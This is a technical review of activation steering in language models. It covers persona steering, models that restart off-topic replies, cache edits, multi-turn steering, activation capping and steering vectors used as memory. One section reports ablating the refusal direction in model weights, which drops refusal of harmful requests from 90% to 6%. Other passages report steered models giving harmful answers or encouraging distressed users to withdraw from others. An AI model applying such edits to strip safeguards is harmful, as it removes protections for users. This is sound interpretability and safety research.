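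They compared places to steer by the average trait score the model could reach while its coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, steering only the three heads reached 61, while steering the residual stream at the end of a layer reached 18. Amplifying and suppressing each of six traits gave 12 comparisons per model, and steering the three heads did best in 11 of them in Qwen and 9 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama came from amplifying the harmful traits, where steering the residual stream just after the attention step worked better. Two larger models had such heads in several layers, so the pattern of three heads in one layer may not hold at larger sizes.

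A steered persona can often go further before collapsing into gibberish if the push is applied elsewhere in the model, so the strength at which it collapses is not the edge of an attractor basin.

### A sharp switch without a second state

Steering and the prompt both influence the reply, and they can oppose each other. When prompts assigned harmful personas, Lu and colleagues' models gave harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, and steering towards the Assistant substantially lowered that rate. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for how the effects of prompting and steering combine.

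They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, that a persona applies and that it doesn't. Text in the context is evidence for one or the other, while steering changes the prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence. On a logarithmic scale the contributions add up:

L = am + b + γNᵏ

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of earlier exchanges that fit the persona, and b sets the starting odds. The constants a, γ and k come from fitting the formula to data, with k below 1 so that each further example adds less than the one before. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is then

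p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

which is the S-shaped logistic curve.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian and two kinds of nihilist. Each prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which the replies fitted the persona, followed by a new yes-or-no question. They fitted the formula's constants at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples are needed to make the persona the more likely option, with a correlation of 0.97. The probability predictions were about as accurate for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

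Made-up constants show how sharp the change can be. With a = 10, b = −14, γ = 2 and k = ½, a prompt with 16 examples gives

L = 10m − 14 + 2√16 = 10m − 6

Without steering, the persona's probability is 0.2%. It rises steeply with m, to 12% at m = 0.4, 50% at m = 0.6, 88% at m = 0.8 and 98% at m = 1. Lowering m from 0.8 to 0.4 returns the probability to 12%, because each combination of m and N gives only one value of L. Raising a to 100 would make the rise ten times steeper but no harder to reverse.

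The switch x′ = tanh(2x + b), from the section on attractor theory, uses a curve of the same shape, but it has two resting states only because its output becomes its next input. Bigelow and colleagues' experiment has no such loop, since they wrote the context themselves and measured the probability of a single word. A sudden jump in behaviour as steering strength increases is therefore not evidence of bistability. Testing for bistability requires lowering the strength again and checking whether the behaviour jumps back at a different strength.

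The formula allows a persona to outlast the push if the model's own replies count as examples. With the same constants, if a model had written 16 replies in character, the probability of another would drop to 0.2% once steering stopped. After 64 such replies, L would be −14 + 2√64 = 2 without any push, so the earlier replies alone would keep the probability at 88%. This goes beyond what Bigelow and colleagues tested, because a real model under steering would also write some replies out of character.

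The formula works only for moderate pushes. Outside a range that varied by persona, answers drifted towards 50%, which is chance, even after long runs of in-character examples. A very strong push therefore made the model's answers uninformative rather than fixing the persona more firmly in place. Steering also had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Because the formula describes averages over many prompts, it is little help in predicting whether any single reply stays in character throughout.

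### Restarting a reply while the push is on

A model can also escape steering within a single reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by steering models off topic. They gave the models 38 prompts asking for simple explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and added a vector for an unrelated topic at every generated token. Most of the vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many features, each ideally representing one recognisable concept.

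In one reply, Llama-3.3-70B, steered with a vector for body positions, began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the steering still had some effect.

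McKenzie and colleagues call this Endogenous Steering Resistance and count a reply only if it contains an explicit restart and the last attempt scores higher than the first. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. They collected more than 4,500 replies per model, and 3.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's met the definition, compared with under 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2. Without steering, the models produced no restarts in 7,892 replies. Vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

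McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the difference between the models comes from size rather than architecture or training. They also applied the push at different depths, at layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B (chosen partly because it gave clearer restarts) and at layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. This left 47 later layers that could respond to the push in the larger model and 13 in the smaller one.

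Restarts occur only in a narrow range of strengths. When McKenzie and colleagues applied the same strength to every feature and varied it in ten steps, successful restarts peaked at a strength slightly below the calibrated average, where they occurred in 1.0% of replies. With weaker steering, the model had little to correct, while stronger steering reduced the text to repetition. The peak was lower than the 3.8% found when strength was calibrated for each feature, because any single strength is too weak for some features and too strong for others.

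### What triggers a restart, and what happens next

A model might restart because it detects the push in its activations or because it reads its own off-topic text. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies as the start of its own answer (prefilling). The unsteered copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. On the same prompts, the steered model restarted 2 to 3% of the time, and about half of its restarts improved the answer.

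So the text alone is enough to trigger a restart, and the push makes a successful restart less likely. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in frequency, because it used replies that had stayed off topic long enough to supply the text and so left out cases where the steered model corrected itself early.

It is harder to explain why the reply stays on topic after a restart, since the vector is still pushing at every token. Perhaps the new on-topic sentences keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes, using a simpler relevance score from 0 to 100. They began each reply with on-topic text from an unsteered model, matched in length to the corrected part of the original reply, and let the steered model continue. The continuations scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 for unaided steered replies and 54.5 for the text that the steered model had written after its own restarts.

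On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the other half might come from the wording of the correction, from internal mechanisms that the restart sets off, or from both. Some of the gap could also come from how they selected the episodes. By their definition, an episode counts only if the restart improved the answer. If they chose the 447 episodes that way, the 54.5 is an average over known successes, while the other two scores come from fresh attempts that could fail.

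They also looked for features inside Llama-3.3-70B that contribute to restarts. They paired the model's answers with the right prompts and then with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero made restarts less common, while an instruction to watch for lapses made them far more common:

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Replies with a restart | Replies with a successful restart |
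|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Prompt says to stop and get back on track if off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Setting randomly chosen features to zero didn't lower the success rate, which was 4.2%, and the 26 features also mattered on 20 new prompts. But three-quarters of the restarts still occurred without them. About half of the features were more active when the answer fitted the prompt, and removing either half of the set reduced successful restarts by a similar amount, so the features aren't simple off-topic detectors.

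With the extra instruction, the model restarted more often, but just under half of its restarts succeeded, about the same share as before. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also led to more restarts without a higher success rate. Both results fit the idea that restarting is partly a writing habit that a prompt or training can encourage, and that the continued steering limits how much restarting helps.

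Even a successful restart doesn't show that answering the question is an attractor, because the user's question stays in the context and keeps pulling the reply back to the topic from outside.

### Escapes that the count leaves out

The 3.8% includes only recoveries that the model announces. If a model drifts back to the question without comment, the judge counts one attempt and records no recovery, so the low rates in the smaller models don't show that they never recover. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge that scored gradual improvement from 0 to 10, but it was unreliable. In a blind check of 40 replies, those it rated 8 or higher received an average of only 3.3 from a human, and some had never gone off topic. Nobody knows how often models recover without comment. The 3.8% can also overstate recovery, because a reply that improves from very bad to fairly bad still counts as a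 success.

The rate may well be lower for personas. McKenzie and colleagues removed the more abstract of the labelled features, including many for conversational style, because models have trouble recognising steering towards them as abnormal. A paragraph about body positions is an obvious mistake in an answer about probability, but a model has much less reason to stop and start again when its answer stays on topic and only the tone is careless or mystical.

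## Steering through a long conversation and switching it off

The effect of persistent steering has only a few hundred tokens to build up in a single reply, but a conversation can run to many thousands. By then, much of the model's context may be its own steered writing.

### How earlier pushes reach later tokens

Steering a model changes the keys and values it caches for each token, and may also change which token it chooses. Both changes affect every later token, where the steering vector is added again.

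The cache's contribution has a ceiling, because attention takes a weighted average. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, analyse a single attention head, and their result implies that if the attention weights stay fixed, adding a vector λr at some earlier positions changes the head's output by

λ · s · Wr

where s is the share of attention that those positions receive and W is the matrix that turns a residual vector into a value. A hundred steered tokens therefore push no harder than one steered token that receives the same total share.

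The effect can still compound from one layer to the next. In a made-up example, each layer's attention passes on a tenth of any change it reads from steered tokens, and 15 layers lie above the steering layer. Each layer then multiplies the change by 1 + 0.1s, where s is the share of attention that goes to steered tokens. At the start of a reply, when s is close to 0, the change keeps its original size. It is 2.1 times as large when s is one half and 4.2 times as large when s is 1, which is the most it can grow through the cache, however long the conversation lasts. Real layers also cancel part of the change, which would lower these figures.

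The effects of steering can also build up through the text the model writes, with no comparable limit. Each odd sentence stays in the context and makes another more likely. Words enter at the bottom layer, so they also affect the layers below the steering layer, which the vector never reaches directly.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, directly measured how much of steering's effect passes through the cache. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and often interrupt it with paragraphs that begin "Wait" and check earlier work. Vitenko built a vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B continue without these interruptions, and added it only at paragraph breaks, scaled to the same length as the state it was added to. He then ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice without changing the text, once with the vector and once without it. Tokens that the vector could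 affect only through the cache had almost the same probability in both runs. The median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

In an earlier test, the steering also kept its strength over long answers. Without steering, 41.8% of the 6th to 10th paragraphs began with doubt, compared with 0.4% with steering. For the 31st to 50th paragraphs, the rates were 46.8% and 0.0%.

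However, Vitenko steered only a small percentage of the tokens, which he suggests may be why the pushes did not accumulate. He contrasts his result with *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that editing the state at every token makes the output incoherent after a few turns. Kang and colleagues instead intervene in attention, following the contribution that a prompt would make there.

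Errors from imperfect edits can also accumulate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method that replaces a hidden state in Llama-2-7B to change the gender a text expresses. The method strongly changed the next token as intended, but repeating it throughout generation made the text much less natural, as measured by the unsteered model's probabilities. Adding a residual correction mostly prevented this.

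### One edit to the cache or a push at every token

If repeated pushes cause the trouble, an experimenter can make a single edit instead. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* processes the prompt normally and then changes the stored keys and values of its last token, once, at every layer:

K* = K + cₖSₖ

V* = V + cᵥSᵥ

Sₖ is the average difference in keys between two kinds of prompt, Sᵥ is the average difference in values, and cₖ and cᵥ set the strength of each edit. Both kinds of prompt contained worked examples, but only one kind included step-by-step reasoning, because the aim was to make small models reason in steps. After the edit, the model generates its reply without further intervention.

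No layer processes the edited cache entries again, so a change made at layer 5 doesn't alter the stored entry at layer 6. In the residual stream, by contrast, a push carries on to every later layer. The paper concludes that a single edit removes the amplification altogether.

The influence of a single edit spreads because later tokens attend to the edited entry, which changes their own keys and values. But the edited token's share of attention will usually shrink as the text grows, whereas under persistent steering the share going to steered tokens grows. The effect of a single edit should therefore fade unless the text already generated sustains it.

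The single edit scored higher than activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons across four reasoning benchmarks and six small models. Many of the gaps were small, and every test involved a short answer to one question, so the results provide little evidence about stability over a conversation.

Researchers also disagree about which part of the cache is safe to edit. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its key. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) changes only the values, on the grounds that the model's position encoding makes arithmetic on keys destructive.

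### Twenty turns under a constant push

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations. They used five concepts, including islands, mathematical operations and negative reviews of art, with 30 conversations per method. After an ordinary opening request, the user sent a fixed series of follow-ups that made sense only given the earlier replies. The cache carried over between turns, and the additive methods shifted every token's activation by a fixed fraction of its norm.

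A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a score of 1 or more counted as a pass. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
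| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Contrastive activation addition adds the difference between two average activations, which is the usual kind of steering vector. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each activation so that its distribution resembles that in texts about the concept. Contrastive covariance steering, Xenos and colleagues' own method, starts from a difference of averages and removes the parts along which other concepts vary more than the target does.

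With the plain difference vector, the concept appeared as often at the end of the conversation as at the beginning, but fluency collapsed, which Xenos and colleagues attribute to repetition loops. With the system prompt, the model wrote fluently throughout but followed the instruction less often as the conversation got longer.

### Lock-in or breakdown?

The vector was still on at turn 20, so the steady 50% could equally come from continued steering or from a persona that has settled in. The concepts were also mostly topics, so they provide little evidence about character.

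The loss of fluency looks much more like breakdown. Each time a model repeats a phrase, it adds another copy to the text it continues from, so a loop may well continue even after the vector is removed. If it does, the loop would be a kind of attractor, but not really a persona. Xenos and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied no penalty for repetition, which makes loops more likely. But the unsteered model stayed fluent under the same settings, so the settings alone can't explain the loss of fluency.

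Repeatedly adding a vector cannot alone explain the loss of fluency. Contrastive activation addition and contrastive covariance steering used the same code to add their vectors at every token, yet fluency ended at 13% with contrastive activation addition and 83% with contrastive covariance steering. One explanation is that a plain difference vector also carries incidental features of the texts it came from, so steering adds those to every token too. In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues built vectors from examples that mostly shared one unrelated topic. Their filter reduced the vector's cosine similarity with that topic's direction from 0.85 to 0.07.

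The plain vector also started with less fluent replies. Xenos and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the opening turn, where only 65% of the plain vector's replies were fluent. Weaker steering might have kept the replies fluent for longer but expressed the concept less. The fluency scores are also rough. In a study of single replies, the judge's ratings correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.19), although both ranked the methods in the same order. Still, the drop in fluency from 65% to 13% is too large to attribute to a strict judge.

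### A correction that acts only outside a range

Lu and colleagues used a different kind of intervention to keep a model in its default persona. Activation capping measures how far the residual vector h extends along the Assistant Axis v, and acts only when that number is below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to exactly τ and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged. With v = (1, 0, 0) and τ = 3, the vector (2, 5, 1) becomes (3, 5, 1), and (4, 5, 1) stays the same. Adding v to both would give (3, 5, 1) and (5, 5, 1).

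The one-variable rule from the section on attractor theory shows how this matters over many steps. Let x be the model's position on the axis, where 0 is normal, and suppose some conversations push x down by 1 at every step.

| Intervention | Resting state in an ordinary conversation, x′ = 0.8x | Resting state under a downward push, x′ = 0.8x − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −5 |
| Constant push of +1 | 5 | 0 |
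| Floor at −1 | 0 | −1 |

A constant push strong enough for the difficult conversation sends the ordinary one far past normal. The floor limits the fall in the difficult conversation and leaves the ordinary one unchanged. It also sets every value below the threshold to −1, erasing differences that a constant push would preserve. Neither method creates a second attractor. If the downward push continues after the floor is removed, x falls to −5.

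Lu and colleagues set the threshold from 912,000 samples of their models answering questions as the Assistant or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The 25th percentile lies near the Assistant's average, so the cap probably makes small corrections to many ordinary replies. Capping one layer was not enough, and the best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

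With these settings, harmful replies to 1,100 prompts that assigned harmful personas fell by nearly 60%. The models' overall performance didn't fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Because Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly for their effect on such prompts, the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

They also replayed whole conversations with the same user messages and the cap on:

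- Told to act as a broker of inside information, Qwen still took the role but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Without the cap, it supplied the information at first, though ordinary how-to questions later brought it back to the Assistant's range.
- A user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious, and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With it, the model discussed the idea cautiously and didn't reinforce the belief.
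- In two conversations with isolated and distressed users, Qwen and Llama without the cap encouraged the users to withdraw from other people. With the cap, both suggested contact with others, and Llama recognised signs of a serious crisis.

Replaying fixed messages makes the comparison controlled but less realistic, because a user who received calmer replies might not have escalated in the same way. Lu and colleagues also used these conversations to check their chosen settings, which means the conversations are not an independent test. The cap stayed on at all tokens in every replay, so the results show that a persona can be held in place, but not whether the model would keep it if the cap were removed halfway through.

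### Keeping the cache, recomputing it or starting again

There are three ways to turn steering off, and each leaves something different behind.

| After the vector is off | What still carries the steering | What a surviving persona would show |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cache | Altered keys and values, and steered words | The conversation sustains the persona, through the cache, the words or both |
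| Recompute the cache from the same text | Steered words | The words are enough |
| Start a fresh context | Nothing in the conversation | Something outside it changed, such as the weights |

To compare a kept cache fairly with a recomputed one, the experimenter has to switch steering off at the same token in both versions and sample many continuations of each.

In their experiment on Qwen, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the cache and also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the most favourable prompt, readings from a late layer identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but never cats or bread. So the cache can preserve quite specific information about what was injected. They did not test whether the model went on to write more about death, which would be closer to a lasting change in behaviour.

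Vitenko's comparison of the two runs also tests the effect of recomputing the cache. In the run without the vector, Qwen read text it had written under steering, with a cache computed from the words alone. For the tokens right after a steered paragraph break, Vitenko found a median ratio of 793 between the probabilities in the two runs, so the steered text alone was evidently not enough to keep the model on the same continuations. This comparison covers only the next token, so an unsteered model might still have continued without expressing doubt, but in different words.

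In McKenzie and colleagues' off-topic experiment, the unsteered model restarted its answers more often than the steered one, so the steered text didn't lock it in either.

None of these experiments steered a persona over several turns and then compared a kept cache with a recomputed one. That comparison would be the most direct test of lock-in and would need no new methods.

A fresh context needs testing only if the weights have changed. In the best-known public example of steering, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 with an amplified feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes it as a research demonstration, which was online for 24 hours. Withdrawing the steered model ended the demonstration, but didn't test how the model would behave after the feature was turned down within a conversation.

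### Steering only the first token

Zhu and Zhu tested which effects of steering persist when it stops almost immediately. They steered the last token of the prompt, or a span of five tokens starting there, and then let the model write with its cache intact. They tested two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment, controlling politeness, and giving the final answer to a maths problem either inside a box or as plain text.

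Steering for one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and it damaged general ability less. In one example, a user asked how to synthesise a dangerous drug. After steering at the last prompt token, OLMo 3 7B began its reply with "Sorry" and continued to refuse without further steering.

That example is easy to explain through the text, since a reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal. The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way because the model has to reason through a problem before it reaches the final answer, long after the steering has ended. The altered cache entry could carry the instruction that far, but so could a remark about the format in the reasoning. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments can't separate a lasting internal state from the effect of the generated words. Recomputing the cache after the first few words would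 help separate the two.

Their mathematics suggests that neither explanation requires an attractor. They prove that, under certain conditions, adding the right vector to one existing token gives an attention head exactly the same output as adding another token to the prompt would. The vector changes both how much attention the token receives and what information it supplies. The result covers one head with the rest of the context held fixed, and the match worsens as the queries from later tokens vary. Still, it suggests that a steered token in the cache acts much like a short instruction in the prompt, which can affect a whole reply without an attractor.

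A stronger push can partly make up for a shorter one. If the experimenter steers several positions at strength λ, the analysis predicts that one position can replace them at strength

β = λ × (total attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on the one position)

Five positions that receive equal attention, each steered at 0.1, would therefore match a single position steered at 0.5. Zhu and Zhu compared steering one position with steering 128 in OLMo 3 7B. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted strength gave the closest match in attention output. It was not necessarily the best choice for behaviour, because steering each additional position also changes the words that follow.

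When steering continues throughout a reply, an effect near the end doesn't prove that the later steering caused it. An experimenter who steers 500 tokens and finds a persona at the end should also try steering only the first five. If the two replies look alike, most of the steering was unnecessary, and perhaps harmful.

### Steering written into the weights

An experimenter can also build some forms of steering into the model permanently. To suppress a behaviour that lies along a direction d, scaled to length 1, they replace every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

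W′ = W − ddᵀW

The new matrix produces the old output minus its component along d. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the behaviour. Ordinary steering doesn't fit this formula because it adds the same vector whatever the activation is.

This changes the model itself rather than its state in one context, so the effect is present in every new context. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect survives ordinary further training. In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they either removed the direction for refusing harmful requests or strengthened one for brevity. They then trained the edited models on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences (RLHF).

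| Average over five models | Refusal rate | Length of brief answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
| Edit, then RLHF | 7% | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, while RLHF removed 2%. Recovery also varied widely by model. SOLAR-10.7B went back to refusing as often as before the edit, but Llama-3-8B recovered less than half of the drop in its refusal rate.

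The behaviour recovered even though training barely reversed the edit. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the weights' original strength along d had returned. The average was about 0.4%, and no run reached 2%. The amount of weight recovery was not significantly correlated with how much the behaviour recovered. The models had apparently learned another way to refuse, though Glass and colleagues didn't trace it.

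Finding a trace of a push is therefore poor evidence that the push still has an effect. Likewise, finding the steering vector's direction in the cache during a steered conversation would not show that the model is still in character.

Glass and colleagues think refusal returned because about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals. If so, the recovery doesn't require an attractor pulling the model back to its original persona. Refusal hardly returned under RLHF, which penalised harmful answers less directly. But the two kinds of training also used different data, and the experiment never varied the proportion of refusals, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

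Training a model on steered text can also build the effect into its weights without editing them directly, so the effect outlasts both the vector and the conversation. Vitenko collected solutions that Qwen3-8B had written under his steering and trained a fresh copy on the shortest correct one for each question. Without the vector, the trained model used 33.2% fewer tokens on a test of 1,000 maths problems, and its doubting paragraphs fell from 21.5 per solution to 1.7. Training on the model's own shortest unsteered solutions reduced token use by only 0.2%. On harder problems, the model trained on steered text used 28.7% fewer tokens but lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

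## Retrieved vectors used as memory

Ordinary persistent steering adds the same vector whatever the conversation is about. A program can instead store many vectors outside the model, each with a key describing a situation, and add a vector only when the current conversation matches its key closely enough. Whether a persona held this way lasts depends partly on whether the added vector can influence the next match.

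### Storing a dislike of jazz

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) builds a store of vectors for things that users say about themselves. Suppose a user tells an assistant "I can't stand jazz music" and days later, in a new conversation, asks what to listen to while cooking dinner. The model can't take the remark into account because it isn't in the new conversation. The program therefore saves the remark's effect on the model's activations and adds it back later, without changing any weights.

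To measure that effect, the program runs the model twice on a follow-up message such as "I want to discover some new music." The remark comes first in one run. In the other, a reference text takes its place, or nothing does. The stored shift is the average difference between the two runs over the tokens of the follow-up:

Δ = Σ wₜ (hₜ with the remark − hₜ with the reference)

The weights wₜ add up to one and are larger where the model was less certain of the next token.

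The key comes from a run without the remark, so it describes the situation (someone wants music) and not the dislike. The program averages the hidden states over the follow-up and subtracts the average state on 100 generic prompts. It then rescales the 256 directions along which states vary most, so that each counts about equally, and normalizes the result to length 1. Without the rescaling, keys for unrelated situations were nearly as similar as keys for related ones.

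A matrix M links keys to shifts. To store a shift Δ under a key k, the program updates

M ← M + (Δ − Mk)kᵀ

If M starts at zero, this gives M = Δkᵀ. In the later conversation, the program computes a query q from the user's messages in the same way as the key, and the store returns

Mq = (k·q)Δ

The vectors k and q both have length 1, so k·q is their cosine similarity. With made-up values of k = (0.6, 0.8) and Δ = (3, −1), a query equal to k returns the whole shift. The query (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6 to k, so it returns 60% of the shift, or (1.8, −0.6). Jumle wrote three follow-ups into each memory, so a real query returns a blend of three shifts.

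Finally, the program adds αMq to the residual stream at three late layers, but only if the best match between q and the stored keys is above a threshold. This gate should rarely open on unrelated text, because the threshold is the 95th percentile of the matches on generic prompts.

### Can a push hold its own gate open?

In this design, the shifts can't directly affect the queries or gates, because the program computes those in a first pass without the memory and adds the shifts in a second pass. The query also covers only the user's messages, so it doesn't change while the model writes its reply. Over several turns, the steered replies could still influence the gate through the text, because they affect what the user writes next and how the model reads it. Jumle tested only single replies, where this can't happen.

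The result could be different if the lookup used the steered state. Suppose the program computed its query from a running average of all recent states, including those it had already pushed. In a made-up case, the gate opens at a match above 0.6, and an open gate raises the next match by 0.2:

| Match from the conversation alone | If the gate was closed | If the gate was open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Opens | Stays open |
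| 0.5 | Stays closed | Stays open |
| 0.3 | Stays closed | Closes |

The gate opens at 0.6 but closes only at 0.4, which is hysteresis. If the jazz shift raised the match, the gate could stay open while the conversation drifted some way from music. If the shift lowered the match, the gate could open, close and open again. Nobody has measured which effect the shift would have. Even if it kept the gate open, the loop would end when lookups in the store stopped, as with self-reinforcing retrieval in a Hopfield network.

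In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) compare the model's hidden state with a vector for a condition, such as a harmful request. When the match passes a threshold, their program adds a refusal vector in all later forward passes. A persona switched on this way would last because the software kept adding the persona's vector.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) gives each number in the hidden state its own gate, so that steering changes a number only while its value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one. Steering of that number therefore tends to stop once it has worked. With the loss of general ability held to a fixed limit, this reduced Gemma-3 4B's toxic continuations from 6.52% without steering to 0.48%, compared with 3.52% for the same method without the gates.

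A controller can also have its own memory. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats common steering methods as proportional controllers, which push in proportion to an estimated error, and proves that they leave some error uncorrected. Adding a term for accumulated past error removes what is left but can make the state overshoot. The controller can then keep pushing after the state has reached its target, even if the model itself stores nothing.

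### What the memory carried over

Jumle tested 41 remarks on two Alibaba models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. The remarks were 15 broad leanings (such as being vegetarian), 12 facts (such as a dog's name), 8 dislikes and 6 single preferences (such as a favourite genre).

The gate kept the memory from changing most replies to unrelated prompts. At a strength of 2, 98.4% of the smaller model's replies to these prompts and 98.2% of the larger model's were identical, token for token, to their replies without the memory. When the program forced the gate open, the figures fell to 5.7% and 10.1%. Each unrelated prompt started a new conversation, so the experiment didn't test whether closing the gate would undo the effects of earlier steering.

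The stored vectors could make the models say a word from a fact, but the models could rarely use the fact as information. Some prompts needed a fact without asking for it, such as a request for a short birthday message to the user's sister. At the best steering strength, the models used the fact correctly in a coherent reply 15% and 12% of the time, compared with 96% and 98% when the fact was in the prompt. Stronger steering mostly produced loops, such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" in reply to a question about the dog's name. This is consistent with the logit lens results, in which the stored shift ranked the fact's word around 70,000th out of about 248,000 tokens halfway through the layers, and the word reached the top ten only in roughly the last sixth of the network.

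Jumle explains this through attention. When a remark is in the context, the model can look back at it for each new question and retrieve what is relevant to that question. The stored shift is a single average, so it keeps only what all the questions have in common. A later experiment on two small models supports this explanation for facts. Replacing the activations at the word "Rocky" with those from the same prompt with "Pepper" in its place switched the answer completely, while replacing them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect.

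A similar limit applies to personas that come from a prompt. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, removed the persona description from Gemma 2 2B's prompt and gave the last prompt token the hidden state it would have had with the description present. This hardly restored the persona, since divergence from the model's output with the full prompt, measured over the next ten tokens, fell only from 3.05 to 2.64, where 0 would be a perfect match. When Xu instead kept the description and subtracted the persona's contribution at that token, words typical of the persona still appeared in 15 of 24 replies, compared with 16 without the subtraction and one without the description. Evidently the model kept using the description through attention. But Xu changed the hidden state at only one token, and steering at every token might have a stronger effect.

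Broad leanings carried over slightly better than facts. A judge model scored each reply +1 if it was coherent and suited the user, −1 if it was coherent but went against the user's trait, and 0 otherwise. At strength 1, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, and a second set of samples gave nearly the same values. With the remark in the prompt, the gains were 0.72 and 0.81. At strength 2, the judge called 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's incoherent.

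Before running the experiments, Jumle registered the prediction that leanings would carry over at both strengths and clearly outperform every control. This prediction failed on both models. Jumle also registered the prediction that the memory would not change accuracy on factual yes/no questions. This failed on the smaller model, where accuracy dropped by 15 percentage points at strength 2.

The failure on leanings depends partly on the judge. The original judge was Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two models under test, and it was the strictest about coherence. Under a majority vote of three judges from other model families, the gains at strength 2 were 0.36 and 0.28, and the memory outperformed the controls. However, one of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, which Jumle otherwise excluded because 48% of the replies it marked as using a fact didn't contain the fact's word. Neither of the other two judges'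 labels supported the claim on their own. Jumle planned a human check of the labels but didn't carry it out. The effect at strength 1 is probably real but small, and the evidence for an effect at strength 2 is much weaker.

### How a stored dislike becomes a like

The text that the program subtracts when it writes a memory can reverse the memory's meaning. In a made-up example, two numbers describe each remark, one for how strongly it brings jazz to mind and one for the speaker's attitude. "I can't stand jazz" is (10, −2), and "I'm a huge jazz fan" is (10, 2). Subtracting the fan's remark from the other gives (0, −4), so jazz cancels and the attitude remains.

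Subtracting the average of similar remarks about rock, pop and classical music, which is (0, −2), leaves (10, 0), which is jazz without the dislike. Without the subtraction, the vector stays at (10, −2), which is mostly jazz. Adding either vector to a later conversation about music makes jazz more likely to come up, and the model may then recommend it.

Jumle found this pattern in both models at strength 1. Positive numbers mean that the replies moved away from what the user dislikes:

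| Reference subtracted | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite remark | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Average of eight similar remarks | −0.38 | −0.37 |
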